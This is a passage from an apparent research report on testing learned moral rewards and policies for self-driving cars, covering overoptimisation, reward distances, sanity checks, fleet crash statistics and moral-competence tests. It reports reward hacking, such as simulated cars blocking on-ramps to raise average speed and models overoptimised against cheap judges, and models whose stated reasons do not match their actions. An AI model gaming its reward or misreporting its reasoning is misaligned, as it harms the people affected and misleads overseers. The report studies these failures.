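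Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal was to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy was average speed. In normal traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter travel time. But the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers stuck. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands.

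| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy modelled on human driving | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no limit on change | −57.38 |
| Average speed, penalty for changing how the cars act in each situation | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty for changing which situations and actions occur | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Both penalties in the table use the chi-squared measure. They prevented the disaster and improved on the base policy, but the researchers report each one at the strength that performed best under the true reward. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

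A penalty on changes in the situations an agent encounters would also discourage it from seeking out dilemmas. Suppose a dilemma arises once in a million steps of ordinary driving, but once in a thousand steps for the trained agent. If nothing else changes, D is about 1, which is large enough to matter in the example above. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which developers of language models commonly use for such penalties, would be only about 0.006.

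### Overoptimisation in recent systems

The standard demonstration of overoptimisation comes from a 2022 study of language models by Gao and colleagues. They used one reward model for training and a stronger one as a stand-in for the real goal. As training continued, the score from the first model kept rising, while the score from the second rose and then fell. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grew predictably as optimisation became stronger.

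Newer systems show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheaper model as the judge to mark answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge marked answers to a separate set of questions. In the medical test with their largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheaper judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In the science test, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

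More accurate reward models don't always prevent unwanted behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to judge short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a reference judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But story-writing models trained with the less accurate judges reached better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

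In one of these comparisons, the writing model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The model trained by the other judge peaked at 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge was also a language model, and it agreed with the story preferences implied by readers' votes only 79% of the time.

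Accuracy also may not reflect how clearly a reward separates good actions from mediocre ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training with a perfectly accurate reward model was slow when the model's scores were too close together. Less accurate models sometimes produced faster improvement at first, but long training on them could lower the true reward. High held-out agreement with people's moral choices is therefore weak evidence that a reward is ready for training, even if the survey covered the right situations.

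All of these experiments used language models, which can produce an enormous range of outputs. A car has fewer controls, but small adjustments of speed and steering over a whole trip also combine into a vast number of possible drives. Cars in the traffic experiment exploited their reward too, although that reward was hand-written. No comparable experiment has trained a car over many steps on a reward learned from moral judgements, so nobody knows how soon its behaviour would deteriorate.

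### What reduces the damage

Yang and colleagues reduced overoptimisation by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones. In the science test, this raised the largest model's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. Its score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. An engineer could leave out terms of a driving reward in the same way, but probably not the penalty for killing someone.

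Another approach is to ask people about the behaviour that training produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a flawed hand-written reward. They then collect comparisons between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's, learn a correction to the reward, and repeat. When a comparison disagrees with the flawed reward, the correction mainly lowers the score of the behaviour that lost. A car that blocked an on-ramp would lose to one that drove normally, so the correction would mainly reduce the reward for blocking.

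On four test problems, including the traffic simulator, this method matched or beat the alternatives within the number of comparisons the researchers allowed, though its advantage in traffic wasn't statistically significant. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually worsened the performance of an agent that gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients.

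The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, with some random noise added. Real raters may not share the designers' standard, and asking them about more of the agent's behaviour won't remove a consistent bias. For a driving agent, they would also need to see whole trips. Otherwise they might approve of the agent's choice in a dilemma without seeing that it had sped up to reach that dilemma.

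Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, separates moral decisions from the agent's task reward. In her example, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge while people may be standing on it or drowning below. A separate module learns rules from a judge's feedback on particular cases, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and works out which rule takes priority when two conflict. Other components then make the robot comply. A larger reward for fast delivery can't outweigh an obligation the module has recognised, but the module can still learn the wrong rule if the judge is mistaken.

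## How can a learned moral reward be tested before an agent is trained on it?

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead. The agent may behave badly because the training failed, even if the reward is right, and it may behave well even if the reward is wrong. Suppose people prefer braking to scraping a barrier, and scraping a barrier to hitting a cyclist, but the learned reward ranks hitting the cyclist above scraping the barrier. A car trained on this reward brakes correctly while its brakes work, so the error appears only when they fail and the car hits the cyclist instead of the barrier.

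A team can catch many such faults by testing the reward directly. The cheapest tests use answers it has already collected.

### Agreement with unseen answers

Held-out agreement measures different things depending on which answers the team holds out. Holding out a few answers from each person shows how well the model predicts people whose other answers it was trained on. Holding out all the answers from some people, or from whole countries, shows how well it predicts people who weren't in the training data. Holding out every dilemma of one type, such as those with animals, shows whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind of case.

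Noothigattu and colleagues do not report testing their individual voter models on held-out Moral Machine answers. Holding out two of each voter's roughly 14 comparisons would have given them about 2.6 million test cases.

The team should also break the results down by type of dilemma, because a good average can hide a fault like the one in the additive model that favoured pets over jaywalkers.

These figures are hard to interpret until the team knows how often people give the same answer when they see a dilemma twice. Suppose they do so 80% of the time (an illustrative figure). If they are certain about 60% of dilemmas and choose at random on the rest, no model can match more than 80% of their answers. If they instead waver equally on every dilemma, each answer matches the person's usual one about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. The highest possible accuracy therefore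 lies between 80% and 89%, and it is lower for a model that gives everyone the same weights.

A model with 78% agreement is close to that ceiling, but 95% would be above it, which suggests a problem with the test. The same dilemma, or a near copy, may have leaked into both the fitting data and the test data. Or the test dilemmas may be easier than the ones people repeated, since people are very consistent when nearly everyone agrees. Reporting agreement separately for contested dilemmas would show whether easy dilemmas are raising the score.

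Mbrice and colleagues give no repeat rate for the two raters whose preferences trained their reward model. They also kept no statistics on how often the graders who applied the codebook agreed with each other. Without these figures, nobody can work out a ceiling for their system.

### Calibration

Held-out agreement measures only whether the model scores the more popular option higher. A model that gives that option a 51% chance of being preferred gets the same result as one that gives it a 99% chance, but under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between the two options' scores is more than 100 times as large in the second case.

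To check calibration, the team gathers the held-out cases in which the model predicts a 70–30 split and counts the actual answers. If they split 58–42, the model is overconfident. Its score gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85, when it should be ln(58/42), or 0.32. The learned score could then outweigh a hand-written safety term that should take priority. If the model overstates every gap by about the same factor, the team can divide all its scores by that factor.

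This takes a fair number of answers. With 100 answers, a true share of 70% will usually come out between 61% and 79%. With 1,000, the range narrows to 67% to 73%.

A useless model can pass a calibration test. For example, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated if the survey shows the two options in random order. Opposite errors can also cancel out. Among cases scored at 70%, dilemmas about age might split 85 to 15 and an equal number about legality 55 to 45, so the team should check calibration for each type of dilemma. Calibration also measures only how well the model predicts the share of people who agree, so a well-calibrated model can still score a death as only slightly worse than an injury.

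### Editing the scene

For some tests, the team needs no votes because it knows the right result in advance. It changes one thing in a scene, scores the scene again and compares the two scores. The scores in the table are illustrative.

| Change | Expected result | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the scene left to right | The scores for swerving left and right trade places | Swerving left into one person scores −2, but swerving right into the same person in the mirrored scene scores −1 |
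| Swap a protected attribute, such as gender | No score changes | Hitting a woman scores −1.1 and hitting a man −1.0 |
| Add a victim to one option | That option's score falls | Hitting a man scores −1.0, and hitting a man and a criminal −0.9 |
| Exchange the people in the car with those on the road | Each group's deaths count as much as before, if the designers want to treat everyone equally | Two deaths score −2 on the crossing but −0.5 in the car |

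The Ethical Decision Head swerved right but never left. A mirror test, which compares the reward model's scores for a scenario and its mirror image, would show whether the reward had this asymmetry before it shaped the policy. The codebook calls for far more left swerves than right, and adding a mirrored copy of every scenario to the training data would balance the two. The mirroring has to include oncoming traffic and the kerb, because otherwise the two scenes have different dangers and should get different scores. Noothigattu and colleagues' model has no input for left or right, so it would pass the mirror test automatically.

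The failure in the gender row is a gap of only 0.1, which corresponds to a prediction that 52.5% of people would hit the man. But a car that always takes the highest-scoring option would hit him whenever nothing else differed. Moral Machine visitors did favour women, so a model that fits their answers well should fail this test. Collecting more of the same answers would not help, so the designers have to decide that gender should not count and then change the reward.

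Removing gender from the inputs may be difficult. The Moral Machine includes gender in characters such as "female doctor" and "male athlete", and its pregnant woman has no male counterpart to swap in.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test to reward models for language models. It includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of a reward model's score depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A driving version might require the reward to differ less between hitting a man and hitting a woman than between hitting one person and hitting two. That would still let gender break ties, so requiring equal rewards is safer for protected attributes.

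Inspecting an additive model's weights instead of running the added-victim test can mislead an engineer. Noothigattu and colleagues' model has an input for the number of each type of character and another for the total number of characters, so adding a woman to the victims changes two inputs. Suppose the weights are −0.5 for each victim and +0.2 for each woman. Killing another woman lowers the score by 0.3, as it should, even though the weight for women is positive. If the weight for a criminal is +0.6, killing another criminal raises the score by 0.1, so the reward fails the test.

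The added-victim test also works for groups much larger than those in the survey, because it is still clear which way the score should move. When one more person is added to a bus carrying 30, the score from a neural network fitted to the Moral Machine's small groups might stay flat or even move the wrong way.

Mbrice and colleagues' codebook would fail a test that swaps passengers and pedestrians, because it counts only pedestrians. Designers who want to favour one group can allow the swap to change the result, but the change should match their intended preference.

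These tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of making. A reward that gave every outcome the same score would pass the mirror and swap tests, so a team shouldn't rely on them without the added-victim test.

### Scoring whole trips

An agent's rewards add up over a whole trip, so the team should also check the totals. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Engineers wrote these rewards by hand, but the researchers say the checks can partly evaluate learned rewards too.

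The simplest check compares two trips that everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car stays parked, and in the other, it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. The researchers could estimate the total reward for both trips under nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. This can happen when a reward function gives points for progress and its collision penalty is too small.

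A more demanding check works out how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that must succeed for driving to be worth exactly as much as staying parked:

total for staying parked = p × total for a successful trip + (1 − p) × total for a crash

Suppose a 10 km trip has a reward of 100 if it succeeds, 0 if the car stays parked and −50 if it crashes halfway. Then p is one third, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly two trips out of three, or about once every 10 km.

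Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

By the same formula, a crash would have to score about −10 million to rule out more than one crash per million kilometres on the 10 km trip above. The penalties in the survey that Rigley and colleagues cite only go down to −1000. A learned score cut off at −3, like the one in the Ethical Decision Head, would be enough only if a successful trip were worth less than about 0.00003, or if another term supplied the penalty.

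Such a heavy penalty could teach an inexperienced agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value during training.

Two more of their checks matter for moral rewards. The first is for terms that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring its results, which the researchers found in 13 of the 19 publications. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A learned penalty for swerving could have the same effect, so the team has to decide whether it reflects a moral view or a rule of thumb about safety. The second check is for double counting, which happens, for example, when the learned score and a hand-written safety term both penalise hitting a pedestrian.

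These checks also require the team to set a zero point, which dilemmas alone can't supply, but the checks are hard to do thoroughly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards, and says it is impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in complex traffic. It suggests that software for generating critical driving scenarios could be a first step towards automating the checks.

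### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sanity checks cover a handful of trips. A reward distance compares two reward functions across a large sample of situations and gives a single number. Gleave and colleagues' version, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has three steps:

1. Collect a sample of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Remove any potential shaping, the harmless kind of change described in the section on reward numbers, from both rewards.
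3. Measure the correlation between the two corrected rewards across the sample, and convert it to a distance.

The correction in step 2 is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averages contain the same terms with the opposite sign, so Φ cancels out. If ρ is the correlation, then

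distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the corrected rewards rise and fall exactly together, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In an earlier example, one model scored no harm, an injury and a death as 0, −1 and −2, and another scored them as 0, −1 and −50. Held-out agreement doesn't distinguish the two models if the choices are between outcomes that are certain. If the three outcomes are equally common in the sample and the reward depends only on the outcome, the correction subtracts a constant. The correlation is then 0.87 and the distance is 0.25, so EPIC detects the difference. But if the sample contains no deaths, the two models give identical scores and the distance is 0.

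Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward they called Mirage, in a task where an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with the true reward and with three rewards learned from a program that knew the true one. The last column shows how agents trained on each reward scored under the true reward, with numbers closer to zero being better.

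| Reward | Distance, sample from random movement | Distance, sample from random and expert movement | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to pairwise comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from expert behaviour | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, smaller distances were associated with better results. Mirage looked better than any of them when the sample came from random movement, but agents trained on it did worst of all. The mixed sample revealed Mirage's flaw because it included expert movement past the wall, followed by random movement away from the goal. A team training a driving agent would similarly need a sample that includes skids, near misses and strange manoeuvres as well as good driving.

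*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's correction step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. The step's random draws can pair a state with a next state that no car could reach from it.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from training on the wrong reward, provided the sample covers what the trained agents do. But the limit is loose, and at distances above 1/8 it is no lower than the largest possible regret. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee that regret is small relative to the difference between the best and worst possible policies. The two proofs are compatible because EPIC's limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, including those the agent can't influence.

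*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC ignores changes in scale and constant shifts as well as shaping. It can therefore miss the errors of scale and zero point in a moral reward that the section on reward numbers describes. The team can catch errors of scale by comparing the complete rewards, after mixing in any safety term. Constant shifts still go undetected, because Gleave and colleagues' proofs assume tasks that never end.

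A larger obstacle is that nobody has the true moral reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a result that several methods share is more likely to be right. A team training a driving agent could fit one reward to each half of its raters, or one to text and one to video, and measure the distance between them. A large distance would show that the reward depends on something arbitrary, but a small one would be only weak evidence that the rewards are right, because both could share a bias or leave out the same feature.

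### Does a better test score lead to a better policy?

Language model developers have the most evidence on whether tests like these predict the results of training. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four for most of the 1,865 prompts. The researchers compared reward models' scores with their performance in two kinds of use.

In the simpler use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that a language model had already written. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers gave little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the one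 being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good results in this kind of training.

*R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that explain their verdicts, also finds a weak link on one benchmark. The accuracy of the verdicts had a correlation of only 0.37 with performance after training, though the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate. A score that also included the quality of the explanations had a correlation of 0.95. A driving team could try something similar if it asked raters for their reasons, which the Moral Machine didn't record.

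*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of only six models, and a correlation of 0.37 among so few could easily be chance.

Agreement with held-out human judgements is probably a better guide for a car that picks from a list of manoeuvres, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal, than for one that trains on the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's examples differ from what the agent produces during training. A driving team could reduce this problem by asking people to compare manoeuvres that its starting policy produces.

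Shang and colleagues weight each ranking error by how much harm it is likely to do in training. For instance, an error about an output that the starting policy almost never produces usually has little effect. In their experiments with language models, such measures typically predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Their proof that errors about rare outputs do little harm covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer an output must be for the proof to apply. A team planning a long run should therefore also search for the manoeuvres that receive the highest learned reward and ask people to judge them, even if the starting policy hardly ever tries them.

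## How can the trained policy be tested before and after it drives?

A reward can pass every check in the previous section and still produce a bad policy. Training may end before the agent has learned to use a manoeuvre, which is one possible explanation for the Ethical Decision Head's missing left swerve. The policy also relies on the car's sensors, so a car that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost will do the wrong thing even under a perfect reward. So the team must also test the finished policy by watching what it does.

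### What to measure

A test needs to measure how often the car gets into dilemmas, as well as how often it takes the intended action in them. The table compares two invented policies, assuming that the better choice in a dilemma always injures one person and the worse choice injures three.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dilemmas with the better choice | 95% | 80% |
| Dilemmas per million km | 20 | 5 |
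| People injured in dilemmas per million km | 22 | 7 |

Policy A does better on any test that starts inside a dilemma, but it injures three times as many people. Tests should therefore start well before the danger appears. In a simulator, engineers can count dilemmas by pausing the scene at regular intervals and trying a wide range of manoeuvres. If the car hits somebody in every one, it is in a dilemma.

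A policy also distributes risk on trips where nobody gets hurt. To measure this, engineers multiply the probability of each possible collision by the harm it would do, then add up the results separately for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. With a single total, engineers could miss a policy that protects its passengers by driving closer to cyclists.

It also helps to record near misses, which a count of collisions leaves out. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, tested a car trained to limit such risks and recorded its time to collision, the time two road users have before they meet if neither changes speed or direction. During one left turn, a version trained without the risk limits came within 0.4 seconds of hitting another car, though the cars never touched.

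### Simulation, replay and search

In an open-loop test, the team feeds the policy a recording of a real trip and compares its choices with the human driver's. The policy's choices don't affect what happens next, so a small steering error never grows into a large one. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions determine what it meets next, so only this kind of test can show the car getting into a dilemma because it was speeding.

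Li and Okhrin built their simulation from recordings of real traffic in six American cities, with 1,300 scenarios for training and 75 unseen ones for testing. Recordings supply realistic situations, but road users who repeat their recorded movements can't react to the tested car. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded vehicle behind may drive into it. Engineers can program the other road users to respond, but then the test result depends on assumptions about how people behave around the car.

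Ordinary traffic seldom contains serious danger, so the team also has to search for failures. It might start with a pedestrian behind a parked van and let a program vary when she steps out, how fast she walks and how wet the road is. After each run, the program tries new settings close to those that brought the car nearest to hitting her. For a moral policy, the program could also look for scenes in which adding a casualty to one group makes the car turn towards that group.

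A search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. For that, the team needs to know how often the situation arises:

failures per trip = chance that the situation arises × chance that the car fails in it

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 trips, and the car hits her in 20 of 1,000 simulated versions of that event (illustrative figures). Multiplying the two rates gives one such collision per 5 million trips, so engineers would have to simulate about 5 million ordinary trips, on average, to see one. The calculation is valid only if the simulated versions are as varied as real ones, and the search covers only the details that engineers allow it to change.

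The team can test whether the moral reward changed the policy at all by training another agent without it and comparing the two. This is called an ablation. Most of the comparisons that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed were ablations, but an ablation can make the effects of ordinary caution look like the effects of ethics.

When Li and Okhrin added a penalty for the risk to everyone on the road, their measure of the risk to others fell from 0.398 to 0.158. But a "selfish" version of the same agent, with a penalty only for the risk to its own car, reached 0.164, so nearly all of the improvement came from making the car more careful rather than from making it count other people. In their full system, which limits risk instead of penalising it, the difference was larger at the strictest limit (0.071 against 0.099 for the selfish version), but both figures had a standard deviation of about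 0.07. They also measured risk with the formulas that the agents had trained on, so the test can't reveal an error in those formulas.

A team with a learned moral reward could run a similar check by replacing the learned scores with one fixed penalty for any collision. If the car behaves the same way, people's moral judgements had no effect on it.

Training also involves chance, because the agent starts from random settings and tries random actions. The team should repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices. Five good runs out of five are still compatible with a 45% chance that the next run goes wrong. Repeated runs test the training method, but the car will use only one of the resulting policies, so that policy needs its own tests.

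### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of independent tests. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If the policy doesn't fail in 300 test runs, we can conclude only that it fails less than 1% of the time. With 75 clean runs, the limit is 4%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. These limits hold only if the runs are independent. If a policy always does the same thing in the same scene, running that scene 300 times counts as one test. The limits also apply only to the mix of situations in the test.

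Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to real roads. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The table gives the miles needed for this and two harder tasks, all at 95% confidence.

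| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and listed simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies among the methods that could help.

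Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's taxis had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and the company reported 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The 100-car fleet would have taken more than four and a half years to drive the about 100 million miles that Waymo added in those six months.

Waymo says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. But a large improvement takes much less driving to demonstrate than a small one. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would need about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers.

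Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. This is a quick way to test software on rare and severe events. But the crashes all involved human drivers, so they can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would cause.

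None of this shows how a car would choose in a dilemma. At the invented rate used earlier, one true dilemma per billion decisions, a car averaging 25 mph would meet one about every 690,000 miles. Collecting 300 would take around 208 million miles, and good choices in all 300 would again show only that the car chooses badly in less than 1% of dilemmas. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, and a new moral component would start with no recorded miles. A team will therefore have to test choices in dilemmas mostly in simulation.

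### Asking people to judge

Testers still need a standard for judging what the car did in simulation. One proposal is a moral Turing test, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers or actions with a person's without knowing which is which. In the simplest version, the machine passes if the judges can't tell them apart. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle on a moral theory first. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* notes that scholars still disagree about what counts as moral intelligence.

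Imitating people is a poor goal for a car, though, because many human drivers speed and follow too closely. A car that copied them would pass the test, while judges would easily recognise one that always kept a safe distance as a machine. The judges also see only the behaviour, so they can't tell whether a car slowed down for a child or for a shadow.

Asking raters which drive was better, rather than which was human, stops the test from rewarding a policy for copying people's bad habits. But ratings can depend on presentation. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that in recent studies many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist. He cautions that a system can perform well without understanding. Presentation may also affect ratings of driving clips, even though they have no persuasive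 prose, because the ethicists in the study by Cecchini and colleagues rated the same stories very differently in text and on video. Ratings are probably more useful for finding manoeuvres that people object to than for certifying a policy.

### Can anyone detect a right action for the wrong reason?

A car that stops for pedestrians at a crossing may be responding to the people or to the painted stripes. The two policies behave the same way at every marked crossing, but only the policy that responds to people stops for someone crossing an unmarked road.

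In a 2026 *Nature* article, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). Most existing tests of language models cover only performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that the evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements on carefully selected scenarios.

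According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues recommend changing both relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario to see which ones affect the answer. At the crossing, engineers could remove the pedestrian and keep the stripes, then remove the stripes and keep the pedestrian. These edits are like those in the previous section, but the team now checks the car's actions instead of the reward's scores.

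*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes four conditions that researchers can check without deciding which side of a dilemma is right. The examples in the table adapt them to driving.

| Condition | Requirement | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Irrelevant changes don't affect the decision | Repainting a parked van doesn't change which way the car steers |
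| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the decision may switch once but not back and forth | As more people stand in one lane, the car may start avoiding it but doesn't later return to it |
| Decisiveness | Repeated runs give the same decision | The car doesn't swerve in half of the runs and stay on course in the other half |
| Pareto viability | The system never picks a permitted option that is worse for everyone than another permitted option | The car doesn't hit a cyclist when it could brake safely |

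The researchers tested nine leading language models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored an industrial site and had to decide whether to act on a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same meaning, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. They also ran versions in which one option was clearly right. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another.

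*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Most driving policies receive numbers or images, so they have no wording to change, but the language model that simulates moral reasoning in Rathore and Griffith's patent application would need these tests.

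Meeting these conditions would be a minimum. A car that always stays on course is stable, monotonic and decisive, so it could fail only the fourth condition. The decisiveness condition also isn't morally neutral. Rafiee let survey respondents ask a car to pick at random among justifiable outcomes, and a car that followed this instruction would fail that condition.

Testers can also ask the system for its reasons, but these may not match what it does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 language models nearly always used sophisticated moral language, whatever their size, and that some of them gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose. The paper suggests testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action.

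*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic. Earlier researchers had marked models' answers to 1,000 moral cases against criteria written by people, and the models did poorly. When the models wrote their own marking criteria, these were closer to the human criteria, so the low scores may partly reflect the test's format. A model can analyse a case well and still act inconsistently, so this result is compatible with Libert and colleagues' findings.

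Testers can therefore detect a wrong reason only if they can construct a situation where it would lead to a different action, so at least one test must separate the right feature from the wrong one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some definitions of moral competence also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current language models lack. A carmaker can test whether its car responds to pedestrians rather than paint without deciding whether moral competence requires these qualities.

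### Rules and crash reports

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require that an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A policy trained on unfiltered Moral Machine choices would probably break this rule, because the site's visitors favoured the young. Engineers could check for this before the car drives by running the previous section's swap test on the policy's choices, with age as the attribute.

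In the United States, the road safety regulator's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving their automated driving systems, including many with only minor damage. The regulator can investigate if reports seem inconsistent. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Dilemma test results could form part of that argument.

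Crash reports can also show who bears the remaining risk. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and reports these reductions in crashes that caused an injury:

| Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93% |
| Cyclist | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 48% |

Rear-end collisions account for about half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The results don't show that the cars weigh anyone's interests, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and never gets distracted would also hit fewer pedestrians.

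Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, to match police records. If one of its cars swerved and made two others collide, the crash might appear in the public reports but not in these percentages. The omission matters more for a policy that decides who bears a risk, so the developers of such a policy should count these crashes separately.

Crashes are also rare, and a crash report doesn't list the other manoeuvres that were possible. Developers would learn more by recording every time the moral component takes over, with the options it compared and the harm it estimated for each. In the earlier illustration, the dilemma detector raised one false alarm every 28 hours of driving. At 25 mph, a fleet covering as many miles as Waymo's did in the first half of 2026 would produce about 800 false alarms a day. If the number of alarms rose after a software update,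 either the detector had become less reliable or the cars were getting into dangerous situations more often. Engineers could find out which by replaying the recorded scenes in a simulator.

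## Should a vehicle follow the crowd's verdict at all?

The tests described so far show whether a car does what its designers intended. If the designers intended it to follow the public's preferences, the car could pass every test and still do wrong, because the public may be mistaken about whom a car should protect.

### The case for asking the public

Noothigattu and colleagues combine people's opinions because there is no agreed moral truth to program into a car. They cite work by Dwork and others on fairness in machine learning, which accepts that designers who have no true ethical principles to work from must use an approximation "as agreed upon by society". If someone later establishes ethical or legal principles, engineers could add them to the system.

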